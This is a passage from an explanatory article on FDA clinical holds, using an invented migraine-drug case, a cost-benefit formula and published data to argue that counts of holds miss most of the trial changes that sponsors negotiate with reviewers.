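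**The sponsor withdraws the IND.** Once an IND is in effect, section 312.38 lets the sponsor withdraw it at any time "without prejudice", so the sponsor can file again later. The sponsor must end any trials under the IND and return or dispose of the remaining drug. If it withdraws for a safety reason, it must also explain that reason to the FDA, the investigators and the institutional review boards. A sponsor can also withdraw a new application before day 30, when there are no trials to end yet. This makes sense if reviewers have found a gap that would take a year to fill.

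**The FDA orders a hold.** This can happen because the sponsor refused to make a change, could not make it in time, or sent an answer that reviewers did not accept. The hold may be partial. For instance, the FDA might allow single doses but not the repeated doses planned for the second half of the trial. When CDER orders a hold on a company's IND by telephone, the division director joins the call. For an IND from an individual doctor or a university, the project manager can make the call on the director's behalf. By then, the sponsor can no longer negotiate. If CBER has to give written notice of a hold on a trial already under way, it may schedule a follow-up call, but only to clarify the reasons.

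The categories overlap. An IND can easily go ahead with one negotiated change and several non-hold comments, all from the same email.

### A worked example

The following case is invented.

A company has developed a migraine pill and wants to give it to healthy volunteers for the first time. It proposes to start with six people, who will each take 150 mg on the same morning.

In the company's rat study, the highest dose that caused no significant increase in harmful effects was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. Dogs tolerated the equivalent of a higher human dose, so the rats are the more sensitive species and the reviewers use them to set the limit. They follow the method in FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), which applies to healthy adults:

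1. **Convert the rat dose into a human one.** A dose that is harmless per kilogram in a small animal may be too high in a large one, so toxicologists usually compare doses by body surface area. By convention, they assume 6 kg of body weight per square meter of skin for a rat and 37 kg for an adult human. The human equivalent is 50 × 6/37 = 8.1 mg/kg.
2. **Divide by a safety factor.** The FDA generally recommends at least 10, because people may be more sensitive than the animals or absorb more of the drug. Animals also can't report a headache. This gives 0.81 mg/kg.
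3. **Multiply by body weight.** For a person weighing 60 kg, the maximum starting dose is 0.81 × 60, or about 49 mg.

The conversion factor of 6/37, or 0.162, fits the principle behind the FDA's method, that equivalent doses rise with body weight to the power of 0.67. To convert an animal dose per kilogram to a human one, one multiplies it by the ratio of animal to human body weight to the power of 0.33. For a 250-gram rat and a 60-kg person, that ratio gives a factor of (0.25/60)^0.33 = 0.164, and the result would be 8.2 mg/kg instead of 8.1.

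The company's 150 mg dose is three times the recommended maximum. For a 60-kg volunteer, it comes to 2.5 mg/kg, which leaves only about a threefold safety margin below the human equivalent of the rat dose. Because all six volunteers would take the pill at once, an unexpected reaction could injure all of them before anyone could intervene.

The review might go like this:

- **Day 16.** The toxicology reviewer works through the rat data and finds that the starting dose is too high. The physician on the team has separately noted the plan to dose everyone together.
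- **Day 19.** The team meets and agrees that both are potential hold issues.
- **Day 20.** The project manager and the toxicology team leader call the company. They explain the two concerns and ask for a reply by day 25.
- **Day 22.** The company considers defending its dose. The FDA accepts a smaller safety factor for some drugs that belong to a well-understood class, but this pill works in a new way and nobody has tested anything like it in people. The company decides not to risk the argument.
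- **Day 24.** It files an amended protocol with a starting dose of 50 mg. One volunteer will take the drug first, and the other five will follow a day later if nothing serious happens.
- **Day 27.** The reviewers are satisfied. They also suggest an extra blood test, as a non-hold comment.
- **Day 30.** The FDA has not ordered a hold, so the IND goes into effect.

The new dose is slightly above the calculated 49 mg, which makes the safety margin 9.7 instead of 10. Reviewers would be unlikely to stop a trial over that difference, since the factor of 10 is a recommendation and a round number.

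The lower dose makes harm less likely. Dosing one person first doesn't protect that person, but it limits how many volunteers an unexpected reaction could harm.

The FDA's file on this IND contains a record of the phone call and the amended protocol. It contains no hold order, hold letter or complete response, so the case would not appear in a count of holds. A 1998 FDA definition of a hold explicitly excluded protocols negotiated this way.

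If the company had insisted on 150 mg, the division director would probably have called on day 30 to order a hold. The company could then have filed the same 50 mg plan as its complete response and waited up to thirty days for a decision. The first volunteer would have taken the same dose about a month later, and the FDA would have recorded one hold.

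## Why do drug companies change their trials before the FDA orders anything?

A company usually changes its trial because a clinical hold would cost it more than the change. It also expects to need the FDA's goodwill for years, and it often agrees with the reviewers about the risk. Legal scholars disagree about whether regulators should secure changes informally, since a change made after a phone call leaves no order for a court to review.

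### The price of refusing

Suppose reviewers ask for a change that would cost the sponsor an amount *c*. If the sponsor refuses, there is a chance *q* that the FDA will order a hold, and the delay would then cost *D*. On average, refusing costs *q* × *D*, so the sponsor should accept the change when

*c* < *q* × *D*

In an example with invented numbers, a company spends $2 million a month on staff, a contract laboratory and reserved clinic beds, whether or not its trial is running. It expects a hold to last three months, so *D* is $6 million. It puts the chance of a hold at 60 percent if it refuses a change that reviewers want. Refusing would therefore cost it $3.6 million on average, and any change that costs less is worth accepting. The company would readily add $300,000 of blood tests, but it would refuse to repeat an animal study for $5 million and risk the hold.

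The most it would pay depends on how likely it thinks a hold is:

| Chance of a hold if the sponsor refuses (*q*) | Most the sponsor would pay for the change |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | $5.4 million |
| 0.6 | $3.6 million |
| 0.3 | $1.8 million |
| 0.1 | $0.6 million |
| 0 | Nothing |

When reviewers clearly mark a comment as optional, *q* is zero, and the sponsor has no reason to pay for a change it doesn't otherwise want. If they don't clearly mark an optional comment, the sponsor has to guess. A company that sees a 10 percent chance of a hold would spend up to $600,000 on a change that the reviewers would have let it skip.

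The formula counts only *D* as the cost of a hold. In practice, a sponsor often also has to make the change to get the hold lifted, as the migraine company would have had to do if it had insisted on its 150 mg dose. Refusing then costs *q* × (*D* + *c*), and the sponsor should accept when *c* < *q* × *D* / (1 − *q*). With the same numbers, the threshold rises from $3.6 million to $9 million, so the company should agree to the $5 million animal study after all. If a hold is certain and the change is unavoidable, refusing only adds a delay, and the only alternative is to drop the trial. If *q* is zero, the threshold is still zero.

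In these negotiations, *q* can easily be high, because the FDA can impose a hold for missing information alone, without going to court. Most of its other demands are weaker. *Litigating Authority for the FDA* (2022) points out that companies can ignore a warning letter or a guidance document. The FDA can then only litigate, and the Department of Justice makes the final decisions in those cases. With a clinical hold, the sponsor would have to go to court, and its trial would remain stopped in the meantime.

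A sponsor can also do this calculation before the FDA calls. *Nudging the FDA* (The American Interest, 2014) notes that drug manufacturers know what the FDA looks for in applications. A company that expects reviewers to object to its starting dose can lower the dose in the first draft, and the FDA will never know the company considered a higher one.

The reasoning behind the formula is familiar from out-of-court settlements. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argued in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* that divorce law mainly provides a framework within which couples decide their own terms. Most couples never ask a judge to settle anything. But if a wife's lawyer tells her that a judge would probably give her half the house, she has little reason to accept a quarter. Cooter, Marks and Mnookin (1982), in *Bargaining in the shadow of the law*, formalized this idea in a model in which a trial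 occurs when bargaining breaks down. Courts encourage the parties to settle but will impose a result if they don't.

A clinical hold is a similar breakdown in negotiations, but the FDA has an advantage because the reviewers' own division director decides whether to impose one, rather than an independent body like a divorce court.

It is less clear how accurately people judge what the law would give them. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a study that interviewed a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats the law's effect on such negotiations as an open question and hypothesizes that it depends partly on how lawyers are involved and whom people turn to for information. If drug companies are similar, a first-time sponsor without experienced advisers could easily misjudge *q* and either give way too quickly or provoke a hold it could have avoided.

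### What the formula leaves out

A fuller version would have two more terms:

*c* < *q* × *D* + *R* + *S*

*R* is how much refusing would hurt the sponsor in its later dealings with the FDA. *S* is how much the sponsor values the change for its own reasons, mainly because it makes the trial safer.

*S* can be large even if the FDA has no power. Suppose a lower starting dose adds $200,000 to the cost of a trial but reduces the chance of an injury that would end the program from 2 percent to 1 percent. If the program is worth $50 million, the change is worth $500,000 to the company. The company should lower the dose as soon as someone points out the problem, whether that person is an FDA reviewer or a consultant.

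Reviewers' knowledge of rival products can also raise *S*. If a reviewer asks for extra heart monitoring and gives only a general reason, the sponsor may suspect that a similar drug from another company has caused irregular heartbeats, and it would be foolish to ignore that possibility. Unfortunately, the sponsor will defer just as much to a reviewer who is merely cautious.

Investors affect *D*. A small company with a single drug often raises money on the promise that its trial will start by a certain date. A three-month hold might cost it far more than three months' spending if the delay makes the next investors hesitate. A large company can absorb the same delay, but it usually has more drugs that need the FDA's approval, so its *R* may be larger.

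*Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy* (Parrillo, 2025) provides the best evidence on *R*. It examines which industries sue the federal agencies that regulate their safety. Drug companies rarely challenge the FDA's safety decisions, partly because they will need the agency again for the next drug or a new use of an old one. Thomas Perkins, who chaired the biotechnology company Genentech from 1976 to 1990, recalled that a colleague had twice talked him out of suing. He concluded that "you don't sue the FDA", because "[t]hey'll crucify you for ever after".

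The political scientist Daniel Carpenter made this fear central to his account of the FDA in *Reputation and Power* (2010), which Parrillo quotes at length. A company can, in principle, refuse and see whether the agency follows through, but most never try because they worry that the FDA will respond with aggressive enforcement, bad publicity, delays to products already under review or rejections of later ones. Carpenter did not claim that the FDA really retaliates, but if companies widely believe that it might, they will behave in much the same way as if it did. He added that a company's standing matters even without retaliation, because the FDA does not have the staff to check everything and has to rely partly on trust. A company that has lost that trust may wait longer for favorable decisions. The former general counsel of a large drug manufacturer told Parrillo that companies were afraid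 of reprisals, but "overly so".

Fear can't be the whole explanation, though. Coal companies also deal constantly with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, and power companies with the Environmental Protection Agency, yet both routinely sue their regulators. Parrillo thinks the difference is whom the regulator protects. The FDA protects drug companies' own customers, whereas mine inspectors protect workers, and coal companies do not bear most of the cost of workers' injuries.

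Drug companies benefit from the FDA's scrutiny because patients can't easily tell whether a drug works. Someone who feels better after taking a pill might have recovered anyway. The FDA demands large trials before approval, which assures doctors, insurers and patients that an expensive drug is worth buying. A company that won its approval in court would lose much of this benefit. The FDA could publicly explain why it still disagreed, and competitors and injured patients' lawyers would use that explanation against the company.

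This argument does not fully apply to an IND, because trial participants are not customers. But a sponsor that persuaded a judge to let its trial start despite the FDA's safety objections would still have to find ethics committees willing to approve it and hospitals and volunteers willing to take part.

If a sponsor lowers its dose after a phone call with FDA reviewers, an outsider can't tell why. The company may have feared a clinical hold, wanted to stay on good terms with the reviewers, or realized they were right.

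### Pressure without an order

Critics of informal regulation are more concerned with its effect on legal safeguards than with why companies comply. The law professor Lars Noah calls the practice "arm-twisting". In a 2008 article quoted on a drug and device law blog (Bexis, 2008), he described how the FDA may threaten a sanction, or threaten to withhold a benefit, to seek "voluntary" compliance with a request that it could not impose directly. *Governance by the Backdoor* (Noah, 2014) adds that the practice is a problem even when the FDA could have imposed the same thing with more effort, because asking instead of ordering bypasses procedures that Congress, the White House and the courts have set to keep agencies in check.

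Potential hold issues can raise either problem. Suppose reviewers ask a phase 1 sponsor to measure its drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. None of the five grounds for a phase 1 hold covers this. If the sponsor agrees anyway, perhaps because the same reviewers are still considering its toxicology data, the FDA has obtained something it had no power to order. By contrast, the FDA could have ordered a hold over the migraine company's 150 mg dose, but because the company gave way, no director had to sign a decision and defend the reasons.

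Courts also have little to review. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that Nostrum, a small generic drug maker, could not yet sue over a letter rejecting its application, because the letter was not the FDA's final action (Parrillo). A reviewer's call on day 20 is much less final than that letter. The government made a similar argument in the 1990s, when the Washington Legal Foundation sued the FDA. According to Noah's *What's Wrong with "Constitutionalizing Food and Drug Law"?*, the main objection in the government's motion to dismiss was that the agency's decision was not yet ripe for review.

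The same difficulty came up this year when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered ABC's stations to file early for license renewal and put them under accelerated review. Disney and ABC sued in August, claiming retaliation for their editorial decisions. As the blog Notice & Comment explains, the FCC has not denied any renewal or imposed a penalty, but the companies are already paying for the process and living with the uncertainty. American courts have developed some limits on this kind of official pressure. But *Ruling by bullying*, an article about governing the internet through threats, notes that these limits came from unusual cases, in which a third party sued or a company resisted.

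A regulator can keep up a legally doubtful policy for a long time if hardly anyone resists. The FDA restricts companies from promoting drugs for uses it has not approved, although doctors may lawfully prescribe them for those uses. In 1993, James Dickinson, who ran a trade publication on the FDA, complained that no company would challenge these restrictions because their future products were all waiting in the agency's "drug-review back rooms". An appeals court did not overturn a conviction under this policy on free speech grounds until 2012, and the defendant was a sales consultant, not a drug company. In 2015, Amarin, a small company with one drug, sued the FDA on similar grounds and won a preliminary injunction. This example concerns marketing, but many of the same companies also depend on the FDA when they run trials.

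*Agency Threats* (Wu 2011) is the best-known defense of such methods. Wu counts warning letters, speeches by officials and private meetings as threats if they warn that the agency may act. He argues that threats are most useful when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. An agency that makes a binding rule too early may be stuck with a bad one for years, but if it does nothing, the public has no say while the industry takes shape. Wu finds informal methods much harder to justify in a mature industry.

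Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replies that agencies have other choices, such as opening an investigation or holding a workshop to establish the facts. He also objects that threats give regulators power without predictable procedures. One of his examples is a 2004 speech in which the FCC's chairman told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms". The FCC then investigated a small telephone company, Madison River, for allegedly blocking internet calls, and dropped the case after the company agreed to pay $15,000. Madison River never conceded that the FCC had authority over the matter. When Comcast challenged a later version of the policy, a court threw it out because the FCC lacked jurisdiction.

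Wu's test gives a mixed result for drug trials. The industry is old and its rules are settled, which counts against informal pressure. But the facts about a particular drug are most uncertain just before its first use in people, and no general rule could set the right dose for every new molecule. Brito's example also fits only partly. The FCC was enforcing a policy it turned out to have no power to impose, whereas the FDA clearly has the power to order a hold. Sponsors and reviewers can still disagree about whether a particular request falls within that power.

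Defenders of the FDA's practice can also point to its speed. The migraine company fixed its trial in four days. A formal hold would have delayed it by about a month, and a lawsuit would have taken even longer. Informal talks are also more flexible. On the phone, a company can offer to monitor volunteers more closely instead of lowering the dose, and find out within days whether reviewers would accept that. During a hold, each such exchange can take a month.

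FDA staff do leave a record, and their manuals require them to involve a manager. These rules protect sponsors from a reviewer who invents requirements. They do less for the public, because INDs are confidential and outsiders normally can't see what the FDA asked for or why.

### Can a sponsor really say no?

The most important reply to Noah is that the sponsor has the right to refuse, because FDA advice is not binding. If a sponsor declines a request before a first trial, the division director must, by the thirty-day deadline, either order a hold, which the FDA has to justify in writing, or let the trial start. ABC has no comparable deadline after which the matter would be settled in its favor if the FCC did nothing.

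If the reviewers' demand rests on a requirement in the IND regulations, the sponsor can also ask for a waiver under section 312.10 (eCFR), even by telephone in an emergency. It can argue that the requirement is unnecessary or impossible to meet, or propose another way to achieve the same purpose. The FDA may grant the waiver if it would not put participants at significant and unreasonable risk.

So a company with good evidence can refuse, and we can use the formula to estimate when it will. Suppose reviewers want a new $2 million animal study, but the company has data from a similar compound that it thinks will satisfy them. If the data reduce *q* from 0.6 to 0.1, the study is no longer worth the money under either version of the formula, unless *R* or *S* is large. The company should then send the data and decline the study. Such disagreement is an ordinary part of the review and probably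 does little harm to the company's relationship with the FDA.

Taking the FDA to court is another matter. Parrillo searched federal court dockets from January 2013 to January 2024 and sorted drug companies' lawsuits by what they were about:

| | Suits resisting the FDA's safety and effectiveness controls | Other suits, mostly over marketing rights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suits | 31 | 39 |
| Challengers among the 50 largest drug companies | 1 | 8 |
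| Suits by trade associations | 0 | 1 |

The suits in the right-hand column show that large drug companies will sue the FDA when enough money is at stake. But most of those suits are about questions such as which company may sell a drug without competition. The officials who decide those questions don't review the company's safety data, so it can sue without upsetting the people who do. Teva, the only large company in the left-hand column, was disputing only whether the FDA should treat its product as a drug or as a biologic.

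Of the twenty companies that resisted the FDA's safety and effectiveness controls, twelve appeared in a ranking of the industry's thousand largest. Only one of those twelve, REGENXBIO, which ranked 618th, sued over a clinical hold, in November 2019.

Companies are just as reluctant to sue the FDA at the end of development, when they have much more to lose. Developing a new drug costs well over $1 billion on average, including failures. The FDA sent 123 letters rejecting new drugs between 2008 and 2023, but Parrillo found no serious lawsuit over any of them. The only company that sued was a contract manufacturer with thirty employees, whose founder was campaigning against the FDA's opioid policy.

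Companies may change their trials partly because they expect to lose in court. According to a 2013 casebook co-written by two former FDA chief counsels, no sponsor had ever persuaded a court to reverse the FDA's refusal to approve its drug. Parrillo doubts that this explains everything, because courts regularly examine other agencies' scientific decisions closely. Small companies still win occasionally. In August 2025, an appeals court set aside the FDA's refusal to give Vanda, a very small drug company, a hearing on one of its applications.

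A trade association could sue on its members' behalf and spare them some of the exposure. But to show it has the right to sue, it may need sworn statements from members harmed by the FDA's action, and each company would rather another company volunteered.

Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often sponsors refuse, because a company can say no by phone and then accept the hold without suing. Their rarity still weakens the argument that sponsors can always force a formal decision and have a court review it. Sponsors can usually get the decision within thirty days, but few will spend the time and money, and risk their standing with the FDA, to have a judge review it.

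## How much regulatory influence do counts of clinical holds miss?

Counts of clinical holds probably miss more than half of the cases in which FDA reviewers find a problem that could stop a trial. This estimate rests mainly on a 1998 FDA remark, because the agency does not appear to have published a count of the trials that sponsors changed to avoid a hold. Arithmetic shows how large the missing number could be, and a few studies of related kinds of review show how often reviewers ask for changes to plans they eventually allow.

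### What the FDA counts

The usual figure for clinical holds is the FDA's count of 125 among the 1,410 initial INDs that CDER received in fiscal 2013, or 8.9 percent. More than half of the INDs on hold became active within a year. The count covers only new INDs at CDER, so it leaves out CBER's products and later holds, such as those on trials already under way.

CDER staff were then following FDA's *IND Process and Review Procedures (Including Clinical Holds)* (May 1998). Under this manual, if FDA and the sponsor agreed on an alternative protocol during the first thirty days, that agreement did "not constitute a clinical hold". CBER adopted the same rule in FDA's *Issuance of and Response to Clinical Hold Letters* (1999).

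The rule's one condition was that the sponsor could start further studies without the FDA's review or approval. In the earlier example, a company cut its trial from three months to two weeks because it lacked animal data. If the company can start the longer trial later without waiting for permission, CDER records no hold, even if the FDA has asked for more animal data. If it has to wait until reviewers have read the new data and given permission, CDER records a partial hold, even though the first volunteers take the drug for two weeks in both cases.

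CDER dropped the sentence about alternative protocols when it revised the manual in February 2018. It also dropped a statement that discussion could resolve most potential holds. The FDA gave no reason for either deletion, and its summary of the revision mentions only the wording on responses to holds. The deletions probably made little difference to the count of holds, because the FDA still defines a hold as an order, and a negotiated change doesn't involve one.

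Under the 1998 manual, CDER also watched its holds more closely than its negotiated changes. It tracked INDs, holds and sponsors' responses every month. Each quarter, a peer review committee reviewed all new holds on commercial INDs, including those already lifted, and sponsors could appear before it. A division that settled a concern by telephone had to document the discussion, but the committee reviewed only holds.

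### Estimating the number of negotiated changes

Suppose reviewers find a potential hold issue in a share *p* of new INDs, and they resolve a share *r* of these with the sponsor before day 30. The rest become holds, so the hold rate *h* is

*h* = *p* × (1 − *r*)

The share of INDs with a resolved issue is *p* × *r*. Since *p* = *h*/(1 − *r*), we can write this as

negotiated changes = *h* × *r*/(1 − *r*)

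With the fiscal 2013 hold rate of 8.9 percent, the results are:

| Share of potential holds resolved (*r*) | INDs with a potential hold issue | INDs with a negotiated change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 17.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.75 | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| 0.8 | 44.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.9 | 89.0% | 80.1% |

If *r* was 0.75, sponsors changed about 375 trials in response to FDA concerns that year, three times the number of holds. The result is very sensitive to *r* at the upper end. Moving from 0.75 to 0.8 adds almost nine percentage points to the share of INDs with a potential hold issue, as much as the entire hold rate. *r* can't be higher than 0.911, because at that point reviewers would have found a potential hold issue in every IND they received. Even 0.9 is hard to believe, since nearly nine in ten sponsors would have filed something that could have justified a hold.

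The FDA's remark that discussion can resolve "most" potential holds suggests that *r* is above 0.5. If so, negotiated changes were at least as common as holds. But there are three problems with reading so much into one word:

- The FDA wrote that most potential holds *can* be resolved, which is weaker than saying that they are. It also wrote this fifteen years before the 2013 count.
- Sponsors resolve some issues without changing anything, for instance by pointing reviewers to data they overlooked. If *r* was 0.75 but only half of the resolved issues led to a change, the share of INDs with a negotiated change falls from 26.7 to about 13 percent.
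- Some sponsors withdraw their IND when they hear that a hold is likely. The formula has no place for them, because it assumes that every potential hold issue ends in either a resolution or an order.

The FDA could probably measure *r* from its own files, since staff have to document their discussions of potential holds with sponsors. The files should show how many issues reviewers raised and how many ended in an order. *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs*, by Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, assesses a pilot CBER ran on clinical holds for cell and gene therapies. A project like this would be a natural place to start measuring *r*.

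### Why hold letters are a poor guide to what reviewers worry about

Holds are also an unrepresentative sample of the problems reviewers find. In fiscal 2013, CDER cited manufacturing problems most often as reasons for a hold, followed by clinical and then toxicology problems. Problems with how a trial monitors its participants are easier to fix within the thirty days than impurities are, so fewer of them end in a hold. The ranking therefore doesn't show that FDA reviewers worry more about impurities than about monitoring.

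Suppose reviewers find 100 monitoring problems and 100 manufacturing problems, and sponsors fix 90 of the first group in time but only 40 of the second. The FDA then orders 10 holds over monitoring and 60 over manufacturing. Anyone who read only the hold letters would think manufacturing problems were six times as common. (These numbers are invented, and manufacturing problems may really be more common.)

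In *Investigational New Drugs Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, Lavoie, Fiorentino and colleagues tabulated the deficiencies in letters that CBER had sent to sponsors of cell and gene therapies on clinical hold, and found that similar deficiencies recurred. The findings are useful to a company that wants to avoid a hold, but they can't show what other sponsors fixed in time, because CBER did not send those sponsors hold letters.

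A sponsor's bargaining with the FDA can become visible when the sponsor refuses to make the changes the agency asks for. The FDA's *IND 110513 MJP2 Type A Meeting Minutes* (2023) concern a trial in which participants would inhale high-THC cannabis daily, as much as they liked up to a maximum, using a vaporizer, pipe or pre-rolled cigarette. The FDA told the sponsor to lower the maximum dose or provide evidence that it was safe. It also wanted a route of administration without the risks of smoking, or evidence that the proposed routes would not put participants at undue risk, since some might never have smoked or vaped cannabis. The sponsor left the protocol mostly unchanged, and the trial stayed on partial hold.

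Reviewers often ask sponsors to lower a dose, and a company that agreed before the FDA issued a clinical hold would not appear in a count of holds. The public record therefore overrepresents cases in which sponsors disagreed with the FDA or could not do what it wanted.

### CBER's falling hold rate

If negotiation replaces holds, the hold rate should fall as the FDA talks more to sponsors. At CBER, the FDA's biologics center, the share of INDs put on hold fell from 26 percent in fiscal 2021 to 22 percent in 2022, 13 percent in 2023, and 8.4 percent in 2024 as of the third quarter. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports these figures from a conference talk by Christopher Joneckis, the center's associate director for review management.

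Joneckis attributed the decline to early communication through INTERACT meetings, better outreach to sponsors, staff training, and new internal practices for imposing holds. He did not separate their effects, and he was describing his own center's performance. The decline could have happened in at least three ways, and the FDA's influence on trials would be very different in each.

For example, suppose that 52 of every 100 INDs in fiscal 2021 had a serious problem, and that reviewers found them all and resolved half through negotiated changes. The other 26 would have become holds, which matches the actual rate. The last three rows of the table show different ways the hold rate could fall from there to 8.4 percent.

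| Per 100 INDs | Serious problems | Raised by reviewers | Negotiated changes | Holds | Start with the problem unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2021 (assumed) | 52 | 52 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 2024, more negotiation | 52 | 52 | 43.6 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 2024, better filings | 16.8 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0 |
| 2024, laxer review | 52 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

The same hold rate of 8.4 percent can result from more negotiation, better filings or laxer review. If negotiation has increased, the FDA changes about two-thirds more trials than before, although holds have fallen by two-thirds. If filings have improved, it needs to change far fewer trials. If review has become laxer, about a third of all trials start with a problem that reviewers would have raised in 2021.

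Each of Joneckis's explanations fits at least one of these rows. A successful INTERACT meeting, for instance, leads to a better filing, and even a full count of the changes made during the thirty days would miss that FDA influence. New internal practices could mean that staff call sponsors more often before ordering a hold, or that they order holds only for more serious problems.

CBER launched INTERACT in 2018, three years before it put more than a quarter of INDs on hold. The program could have had a delayed effect, because sponsors may need a few years to get from an INTERACT meeting to an IND, but the timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to INTERACT.

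Congress was also putting pressure on CBER. In March 2023, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House health subcommittee wrote to the center's director. They complained that CBER seemed to be ordering holds on some cell and gene therapies over issues it might have resolved by talking to the sponsor (Pink Sheet, *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*, 2023). They also objected that CBER was increasingly answering sponsors only in writing, when a simple meeting could have cleared up some of the problems (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). CBER may have responded by negotiating more, but it may also have become more reluctant to order holds, including ones it should have ordered.

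Data that Pink Sheet obtained through a freedom of information request showed that holds on cell and gene therapies had fallen 52.3 percent from an earlier high, while holds on drugs had reached a twelve-year high. This difference makes it less likely that the fall came from the whole industry writing better applications or the entire FDA relaxing its standards. Something specific to CBER or its products was probably involved. However, these are numbers of holds, not rates, and a center that receives more INDs will tend to order more holds.

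A fall in holds could also hide a rise in withdrawals. If CBER staff know that Congress is watching the hold rate, they have some reason to suggest on day 28 that a sponsor withdraw and refile later, which would delay the trial just as a hold would. There is no evidence that this happened at CBER, but the rates Joneckis gave cover only holds, so they can't rule it out.

Laxer review is not necessarily worse. If the members of Congress were right, some of the holds in 2021 were unnecessary, and some of the 35 trials in the last column of the table had problems that didn't justify stopping a trial. To find out, the FDA would have to check whether the trials it allowed in 2024 later had more safety problems than those it allowed in 2021.

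### Studies that found the hidden changes

The most relevant evidence comes from expanded access, in which doctors ask to give a seriously ill patient an unapproved drug outside a trial. *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2*, by Jarow, Lemery and Bugin, covers almost 9,000 applications over ten years, of which the FDA allowed 99.3 percent. The FDA turned down 38 emergency requests, often because the patient was stable on current treatment. It did not allow 24 non-emergency requests to proceed, for reasons such as unsafe dosing or an incomplete application.

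The FDA allowed nearly all of these applications, but it recommended changes to some of them. Jarow and colleagues also read in depth a random sample of 150 non-emergency applications for single patients, all of which the FDA had allowed. In 11 percent, the FDA had recommended changes to the dosing, the safety monitoring or the informed consent. With a sample this small, the true share could be from about 7 to 17 percent. Even the low end is ten times the share of applications that the FDA turned down.

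Gottlieb (2017), then the FDA's commissioner, gave Congress a similar figure in *Examining Patient Access to Investigational Drugs*, testifying that the agency made "meaningful changes in approximately 10 percent" of expanded access cases. He may have been relying on the same study, so his figure is not necessarily independent support. He also referred to changes, while Jarow and colleagues referred to recommendations, and a doctor might not follow every recommendation.

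At least some of these contacts work like the FDA's calls to drug companies. The FDA says in *For Physicians*, its guide to requesting access for a single patient, that it may ask the doctor for more information "in order to avoid placing the IND on hold".

The ratio from expanded access does not carry over to ordinary INDs. In expanded access, the FDA recommended changes in 11 percent of the sampled applications and turned down 0.7 percent of all applications, a ratio of about sixteen to one. The hold rate for INDs in fiscal 2013 was 8.9 percent, so the same ratio would mean that sponsors negotiated changes to about 140 percent of them, which is impossible.

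The 11 percent figure could be too high or too low for ordinary trials, because the two kinds of application are so different. A doctor treating one patient fills in a short form, which Gottlieb said takes about 45 minutes. The doctor often can't see the drug company's confidential data, but FDA reviewers can, so the reviewers may know that the proposed dose has already harmed someone in a trial. A company that files its own IND has its own data and usually a staff of specialists, which should leave reviewers with fewer obvious errors to correct. But it also files far more material, so reviewers may find more to question. For applications of either kind, the FDA can allow nearly all of them and still ask for changes to a good number.

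#### Botanical drugs

*Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses data closer to what we need, from an FDA database that records what happened to each IND after thirty days. It covers 739 INDs for drugs made from plants, algae or fungi, which the agency received from 1984 through 2020.

| Outcome after thirty days | Cancer | Other conditions | All |
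|---|---|---|---|
| Safe to proceed | 175 | 282 | 457 (62%) |
| Hold | 56 | 111 | 167 (23%) |
| Withdrawn | 12 | 14 | 26 (4%) |
| Other | 11 | 78 | 89 (12%) |
| Total | 254 | 485 | 739 |

The true number of negotiated changes could be well above or well below the 89 outcomes recorded as "other." Those 89 include requests for information, which are not changes to the trial, as well as studies that turned out not to need an IND and cases in which staff recorded the outcome under a different term. And if a sponsor lowered its dose on day 24 and got permission to start on day 30, the database would presumably list its IND as safe to proceed rather than "other."

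The withdrawals are more informative. There was about one withdrawal for every six holds, so counting only holds would miss some trials that did not start on schedule. Park and colleagues attribute both holds and withdrawals to insufficient information or safety concerns. Withdrawals can outnumber holds where holds are very rare. Slides published by the National Academies describe an FDA analysis of 1,332 expanded access requests in oncology from 2012 to 2014. The FDA put two on hold, and doctors withdrew four before it decided.

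The botanical study is also relevant to CBER's decline because it gives an example of hold decisions depending on more than the quality of the filing. FDA reviewers allowed 69 percent of the cancer INDs to proceed but only 58 percent of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that the agency may be more flexible when patients have a terminal disease. They add that reviewers sometimes accept evidence of safe past use in people instead of animal toxicity studies, if the sponsor answers the agency's main questions about quality and safety. An IND recorded as safe to proceed may have involved a good deal of discussion.

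Botanical products are unusual because a mixture of herbs may contain active ingredients that nobody has identified. In fiscal 2013, the FDA put them on hold more than twice as often as ordinary INDs. Their withdrawal rate is therefore a weak guide to the rate for other drugs.

#### French ethics committees

The highest figure comes from outside the FDA. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* (Decullier, Lhéritier and Chapuis, 2005) followed 976 protocols approved in 1994 by 25 of France's 48 research ethics committees. The committees approved only 31 percent without requesting changes. They required major revisions to 555 protocols, or 57 percent, and 181 of these needed at least a second round. The same committees recorded only 16 rejected protocols, plus 48 that investigators withdrew before approval.

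A count of rejections would therefore have missed almost everything the committees did. The revisions also took time, with a median of 48 days to approval for protocols that needed major revisions, compared with 16 days for those without modifications.

But an ethics committee looks for different things than the FDA does. Nearly half of the French committees' points concerned the information given to patients or how investigators obtained consent. Only 8 percent concerned who could take part in the study, and 5 percent its sample size. A few were about insurance. FDA reviewers rarely consider stopping a first trial over matters like these. Also, a third of the French protocols did not involve drugs.

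The committees also had more leverage than FDA reviewers. Investigators could not start without a committee's approval, so a committee could withhold approval until the consent form was clearer, whereas an FDA reviewer needs legal grounds for a hold. For both reasons, 57 percent is probably too high an estimate for changes that avoid a clinical hold. The French study is better evidence that reviewers can shape most research while rejecting hardly any.

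### Changes that would have happened anyway

Counting every change a sponsor makes after hearing from reviewers could overestimate the FDA's influence. Some changes are trivial, such as correcting a table or rewording a sentence in the investigator's brochure. Others would have happened without the FDA. A hospital's ethics committee might have asked for the same extra blood test, or the sponsor's own doctors might have noticed that the starting dose was too high.

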